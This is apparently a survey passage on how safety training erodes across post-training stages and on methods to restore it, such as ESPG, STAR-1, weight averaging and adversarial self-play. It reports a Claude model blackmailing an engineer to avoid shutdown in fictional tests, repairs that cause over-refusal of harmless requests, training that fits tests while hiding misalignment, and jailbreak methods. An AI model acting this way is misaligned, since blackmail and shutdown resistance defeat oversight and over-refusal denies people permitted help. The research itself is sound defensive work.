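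The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks, and a language model scores each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. Plaut collected attempts from 27 models and made preference pairs from those whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then trained four models on half of the tasks, first on safety pairs and then on helpfulness pairs, and tested them on the other half with a different judge from the one that scored the training data.

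The study measures how much of the safety gain remains:

$$
\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}
$$

Each $S$ is the safety score after the corresponding training. If the scores were 2.3 after both stages, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.5 after safety training alone, persistence would be (2.3 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5), or 80%.

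| Model | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

Plaut expected helpfulness training to cause a large loss. The value above 100% is probably noise, since its confidence interval runs from 81% to 138%. Doubling $\beta$, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model, did not change the average, so the stronger pull doesn't seem to explain why the safety gains lasted.

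When the order was reversed and safety training came second, only 11% of the helpfulness gain remained at the lower $\beta$ and 4% at the higher one. Putting safety last may therefore protect it but remove most of the helpfulness gain.

Across all the runs, models that became safer also became less helpful. Training on both goals at once did not avoid this trade-off, possibly in part because the combined training set was smaller than the others. A model can be both safe and helpful on these tasks, since OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness.

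The result is evidence that erosion is not inevitable, but it comes from one benchmark and from training small add-ons to the weights. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo the first stage. The models learned to ask questions and check before acting, which may survive later training better than refusing harmful requests.

#### When a later stage overwrites an earlier one

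In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one goal and then another. They tested several pairs of goals in both orders, using four public datasets. For each goal, they measured the share of held-out answer pairs on which the trained model favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one more than the original model did. A score of 50% means that training favoured neither answer overall.

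| Dataset | First goal | Second goal | First goal's score after stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
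| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Harmlessness partly faded in HH-RLHF but not in PKU-SafeRLHF, where the model had learned it far more strongly. In UltraFeedback, the goals were compatible and reinforced each other. Plaut's safety pairs also had a clear contrast. Both studies are consistent with the idea that a strong, unambiguous safety signal is better preserved through later training, but neither tested this directly by varying only the contrast.

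Bhandari and colleagues found little sign that the losses occur because the second goal pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the first. The gradients for the two goals were almost at right angles in all eight runs, including those in which performance on the first goal fell. However, they measured gradients at only a few points in each run and only in the small set of added weights. They suggest that the model may instead drift once it no longer sees the earlier data. If so, mixing some safety pairs into the later stage could help, although they did not try it.

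These scores come from the probabilities of fixed answers, and the model never had to respond to a harmful request. Because both answers can lose probability, even a score of 95.9% doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses.

After first-stage training only on helpfulness, the harmlessness score was 41.1% with HH-RLHF, which weakened the preference for harmless answers, and 73.5% with PKU-SafeRLHF, which strengthened it. These results suggest a quick test of a general preference dataset, in which a developer could train on the planned data alone for a short time and score the model on a fixed set of safety pairs. A fall below 50% would be a reason to change the mixture before the full run. A sample of generated answers would show whether refusals had already started to disappear.

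## How to restore safety after it has fallen

Developers can make a finished checkpoint safer without repeating the training stage that damaged it. Latif and colleagues, who audited the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, also developed a repair method called ESPG (evolution strategies with a post-training guardrail). They tested it on VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B that gives more unsafe responses than its predecessor.

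### Repair by random changes to the weights

ESPG finds safer weights by trial and error. Each of its 300 training steps has five parts:

1. Make 30 copies of the current model and add small random numbers to the weights of each copy.
2. Have each copy respond to ten prompts, and have a judge grade the responses.
3. Average each copy's rewards and standardise the 30 averages, so that copies with above-average rewards get positive scores and the rest get negative ones.
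4. Multiply each copy's random numbers by its score, and average the results over all the copies.
5. Move the current model's weights in that direction, and pull them slightly back towards their starting values.

In symbols, the last two parts are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat g_t &= \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} z_i\,\varepsilon_i \\
\theta_{t+1} &= (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_t + \alpha\lambda\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha\,\hat g_t
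\end{aligned}
$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of copy $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is its list of random numbers before scaling, and $\theta_t$ is the set of weights after $t$ steps. Suppose there are only two copies, one with a certain weight raised ($\varepsilon = 1$) and a score of +1, and the other with that weight lowered ($\varepsilon = -1$) and a score of −1. Multiplying each copy's score by its $\varepsilon$ gives 1 in both cases, so the update raises that weight.

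The copies only have to generate text, so the method needs no more graphics memory than running the model does. With $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $\lambda = 10$, each step pulls the weights 0.5% of the way back to their starting values. This pull is meant to limit damage to other abilities. It can't restore safety by itself, because the starting weights are those of the unsafe model.

#### The reward and the safety prompt

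The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, grades responses from 1 to 5. For a harmful request, it grades how far the answer and the reasoning each fulfil the request ($g_{\text{ans}}$ and $g_{\text{tr}}$). For a harmless one, it grades how helpful the answer is ($g_{\text{help}}$). The reward is

$$
r =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if there is no final answer} \\[2pt]
\dfrac{g_{\text{help}} - 1}{4} & \text{if the request is harmless} \\[6pt]
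0.75\,\dfrac{5 - g_{\text{ans}}}{4} + 0.25\,\dfrac{5 - g_{\text{tr}}}{4} & \text{if the request is harmful}
\end{cases}
$$

Refusing a harmful request earns a reward of 1 if the reasoning before the refusal is harmless, and 0.75 if it is fully harmful. If the model writes no reasoning, the reward depends only on the answer. Refusing a harmless request earns 0, so a model that refused everything would average at most 0.5 on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

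The training set has only 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, but the method still requires a lot of judging. A full run generates 90,000 responses, and for harmful requests the judge grades the reasoning and the answer separately.

During training, a system prompt tells the model to decide first whether a request is safe, refuse harmful requests even when they are presented as fictional or educational, and help with the rest. Without this prompt, every copy might respond unsafely to a difficult request, and the rewards would not favour any of them. Latif and colleagues remove the prompt for testing because people who download an open model may not add one. In an exploratory training run without the prompt, the unsafe rate was between 16.3% and 21.4% over the first 50 steps. The run was too short to show how much the prompt contributes to the final result.

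#### Results on VibeThinker-3B

The safety test used 200 harmful requests, half from AILuminate and half from SORRY-Bench, with eight responses to each. The mathematics test had 200 competition problems. All three trained versions are checkpoints from step 150, where their reward on separate validation prompts was highest.

| Model | Unsafe responses, including reasoning | Unsafe final answers | Mathematics problems solved |
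|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.5% | 12.3% | – |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 16.6% | 186 |
| ESPG without the pull | 13.8% | 14.9% | 183 |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 10.4% | 185 |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 16.4% | 176 |

ESPG reduced unsafe responses by about a third, which returned the model to roughly the safety level of Qwen2.5-3B. The 95% confidence interval for the safety improvement is 3.5 to 7.6 points. The model solved one fewer mathematics problem after ESPG.

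Without the pull, the unsafe rate was 3.8 points higher, and it isn't clear why. Latif and colleagues suggest that the pull limits random drift and may preserve the model's internal representation of refusal, but they did not measure either. In their simplified model of the process, the pull shrinks useful and random movement by almost the same share, about 30% after 150 steps, so less drift alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

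Nobody knows whether ESPG increased over-refusal, because the only test on harmless requests counted refusals as safe. In addition, 15 of the test's 32 prompts were also training prompts. The reward discourages refusing harmless requests, but no test measured how often the model still refused them.

#### The comparison with GRPO

Latif and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO, using the same reward and safety prompt. With 30 prompts, GRPO's unsafe rate was 21.3%, worse than the original model's, so they used 1,000 prompts for the main comparison. They think the safety prompt left GRPO with little to learn from, because when all eight responses to a request are clean refusals, each has zero advantage. ESPG compares copies of the model over ten prompts each, so exact ties are unlikely. They did not report how often ties occurred in GRPO.

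The comparison doesn't show that evolution strategies are better in general. GRPO used different prompts and generated only 19,200 responses, and each method was run with one training seed. Some of the GRPO model's loss in mathematics also came from unfinished responses, since it gave no final answer to 49 problems, compared with 23–26 for the other versions.

#### The same judge in training and testing

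Claude Opus 4.8 graded both the training and test responses by nearly the same criteria, so ESPG could have learned to satisfy this judge rather than to be safer. There is some independent evidence of improvement from SORRY-Bench's own judge, which found that VibeThinker-3B fulfilled 38.5% of the original SORRY-Bench requests before the repair and 19.0% after it. On the most effective of 20 rewordings, the share fell from 58.8% to 23.4%. The settings for the two models may not have matched exactly, so these differences are less reliable than those in the main test.

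The main test also wasn't completely new. Its prompts did not appear in training, but they came from the same two benchmarks as the harmful training prompts, and Latif and colleagues had already checked earlier versions of the method on them. Outside researchers can rebuild ESPG from the published equations, but they can't fully audit the original run because the public code lacks the exact component that updated the weights.

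### A short fine-tune on safety reasoning

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) restored safety in reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,000 examples. They started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. They then gave DeepSeek R1 each request along with a safety policy for that type of harm, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the policy and sound reasoning. 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers chose 1,000 of these to keep a range of harms and sources.

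Training an 8B model for five passes through the data took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. The table covers five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. "Safe responses" is the average over StrongReject, WildJailbreak and two other sets of harmful prompts, and "reasoning" is the average over five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge.

| Model | Safe responses before | After | Reasoning before | After |
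|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8 | 76.1 |

These gains are much larger than ESPG's, but the models also started out far less safe. The judge was Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that was not used to select the training data. Reasoning scores fell only slightly on average, but scores on individual tests changed more. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the 7B and 14B models each lost 5.5 points, while the 32B model gained 7.4.

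The repair caused over-refusal. Two of the repaired models answered an average of only 68.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest. When Wang and colleagues added up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the training requests, the average rose to 78.1%, but safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. The 7B model reached 93.3% with STAR-1 but only 70.6% with 40,000 examples from an earlier safety dataset. The format also has to suit the model. Removing the written reasoning from the examples lowered the safety scores of three reasoning models by an average of 18.5 points, but ordinary assistants gained 14.3 points without the reasoning and 10.7 with it. Examples without reasoning would probably work better for a model like Olmo 3 Instruct, which doesn't write out its reasoning.

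### Averaging with a safer checkpoint

A developer who still has an earlier, safer checkpoint can average its weights with those of the damaged model:

$$
\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{earlier}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{later}}
$$

If a weight is 0.20 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.30 in the later one, averaging them with $\lambda = 0.7$ on the later checkpoint gives 0.27. Averaging needs no data or training, so trying several values of $\lambda$ takes only as long as testing the resulting models. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that averaging reduces the safety loss from fine-tuning on a task while preserving performance on that task.

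Averaging a model with an earlier checkpoint restores safety only if the earlier checkpoint is safer. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged each of two assistants with its base model, and the assistants' scores on a toxicity test fell towards those of the base models. For Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the SFT checkpoint is the obvious candidate because its average safety score was higher than that of either later stage. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored far higher than its SFT checkpoint, so averaging the two would probably make the model less safe.

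Averaging models to restore safety can severely reduce capability. In *ReasonAny* (2026), a plain average of a 14B reasoning model and a safety-trained model scored 50.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 86.4 for the reasoning model alone. Two checkpoints from the same training run should be more alike than those two models, so averaging them may reduce capability less, but a developer would have to measure the loss.

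*SafeMERGE* (2025) tries to limit this drawback by averaging only the layers that fine-tuning has degraded. It requires a separate model fine-tuned on safety data, which developers can reuse for later repairs. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that the choice of layers matters. The study copied weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training. Copying the MLP layers, which process each token separately, recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention layers, but adding more safety-trained layers sometimes reduced refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) copies only the direction that controls refusal from the original model into the fine-tuned one.

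### A small learned patch

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts a prefix in front of every prompt. The prefix consists of 50 artificial tokens, each a list of numbers learned in training. For Llama 2 7B, the prefix has about 205,000 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameter count.

Training the prefix requires only text outputs from the safer model. SFT first trains the prefix to make the damaged model imitate those outputs. DPO then trains it further, using the safer model's answers as chosen and the damaged model's answers as rejected. SFT alone kept the text fluent but improved safety little, while DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse. A developer could use their own SFT checkpoint as the safer model.

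Arif and colleagues tested patches for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests on 7B to 13B models. For toxicity, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt and scored them with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. The patch greatly reduced toxicity in Llama 3 8B, while the written instruction "Generate safe responses" helped only slightly. The patched model's text was about as fluent as the safer model's. Fluency is a weak test of capability, so a developer would also want to check mathematics, code and over-refusal.

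A patch is easy to send to customers, but they can remove it just as easily, so it suits a service that the developer runs better than a model that people download. The same is true of *HyperSafe* (2026), which adds a small separate safety network and also leaves the original weights unchanged. A second network generates the safety network's weights from the fine-tuned model's activations, so developers don't have to train a new safety network for each checkpoint.

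### Training against an adversary

Repairs that use a fixed set of attacks may not protect against new ones. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites requests to get past the defender's refusals, and the defender responds to them. The defender is rewarded for avoiding harmful output, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look dangerous, which penalises a defender that refuses everything.

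Liu and colleagues prove that if neither the attacker nor the defender could do better by changing its strategy, the defender would respond safely to every prompt. If some prompt still got an unsafe response, the attacker would send it, and the defender would do better to refuse. The proof counts a response as safe if the reward model rates it safe, and real training stops well before the point where neither side can improve.

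Training used 26,000 requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless, and 30,000 ordinary answers that the original model had written. The table gives scores before and after this training. The last row shows a version of Llama whose refusals had been deliberately removed, so it comes closest to testing whether the training can restore lost safety.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
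|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7 → 16.3 |

The last model regained most of its refusals but also refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts. The ordinary answers protect chat quality but reduce safety somewhat. Without them, only 27.2% of the attacks succeeded against the 14B model, but its AlpacaEval score fell to 21.0.

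Training with the adversary seems to help. When a 14B model trained only as defender, on fixed prompts and the same ordinary answers, 50.5% of the attacks still succeeded. For Llama 3.1 8B, training took about three and a half hours with or without the adversary.

WildGuard both supplied the rewards and judged these results, and the training requests came from WildJailbreak, so Liu and colleagues also ran other attacks with other judges. On the 14B model, the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a jailbreak, fell by about half, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, fell by only about an eighth, from 76% to 66%.

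### When a restored score does not mean restored behaviour

Training meant to restore safety can improve a model's results on one kind of test without changing its behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this at Anthropic. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and then trained it on several datasets.

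| Training data | Tokens | Unethical choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To get answers with ethical reasoning, they added an instruction about values when generating the data and removed it before training, much as ESPG does with its safety prompt.

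Training on situations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate automated audits. The advice data was much less like the tests because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to advise. Training on it matched the best test result with 1/28 as much data and did better in the audits. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have missed this difference in the audits and judged the two repairs equally good.

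Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They still consider such training sensible for narrow problems, such as weakness to a specific jailbreak. Their experiments measured harmful actions rather than refusals, but the same risk applies to any repair whose training prompts come from the test benchmark. A repaired model may also refuse more because it recognises the test.

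Later training can also undo a repair. In a smaller Claude model, improvements from training on documents about Claude's intended values lasted through reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. In a separate project, Anthropic used AI agents to look for ways to fix alignment failures, but did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

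### A worked acceptance test

Before testing a repair, a developer should decide how much worse than the last safe checkpoint the repaired model may be. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two models are equally safe, because a small test can miss a large difference. It is better to require that even the unfavourable end of the confidence interval stays within the limit:

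$$
d + 1.96\,\text{SE} \le m
$$

Here $d$ is how much worse the repaired model scored, SE is the standard error of that difference, and $m$ is the limit.

Suppose a model was safe after SFT but became less safe during DPO, and the developer has two repaired versions, A and B. The developer compares their safety with the SFT checkpoint's, and their capability with the DPO checkpoint's because the repair is supposed to keep what the model learned during DPO. The scores and limits in the table are invented for illustration. The numbers in brackets are the worse end of each interval, in percentage points.

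| Measure | Prompts | SFT | DPO | Repair A | Repair B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, familiar benchmarks | 2,000 | 5.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% (+0.3) | 5.4% (+1.8) | +2 |
| Harmless lookalikes refused | 1,000 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% (+7.1) | 4.5% (+2.3) | +3 |
| Unsafe responses, unseen benchmark | 2,000 | 6.0% | 13.0% | 9.0% (+4.6) | 6.6% (+2.1) | +3 |
| Capability, accuracy | 2,000 | 72.0% | 80.0% | 79.8% (−2.7) | 79.6% (−2.9) | −3 |

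Repair A scores best on the familiar benchmarks, even better than the SFT checkpoint, but fails the test because it refuses too many harmless prompts and much of its improvement disappears on the unseen benchmark. Repair B passes all four checks.

Whether a model passes depends on the number of prompts as well as the limits. With only 250 harmless prompts, the number in XSTest, the interval for repair B would reach +4.0, so the model would fail even with the same score. A paired test on saved labels would usually give a narrower interval.

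Averages can also hide rare but serious failures, so the developer could add a separate limit for the most dangerous subjects, such as no unsafe responses to 300 requests about weapons. Even if the model meets that limit, its true rate of unsafe responses to such requests could still be up to 1%.

The judge that scores the unseen benchmark should not have been used in the repair, and the test should leave out any safety prompt that won't be present when people use the model. If the developer designed repair B after seeing repair A's results on the unseen benchmark, that benchmark is no longer unseen, so B should be tested on a new one.
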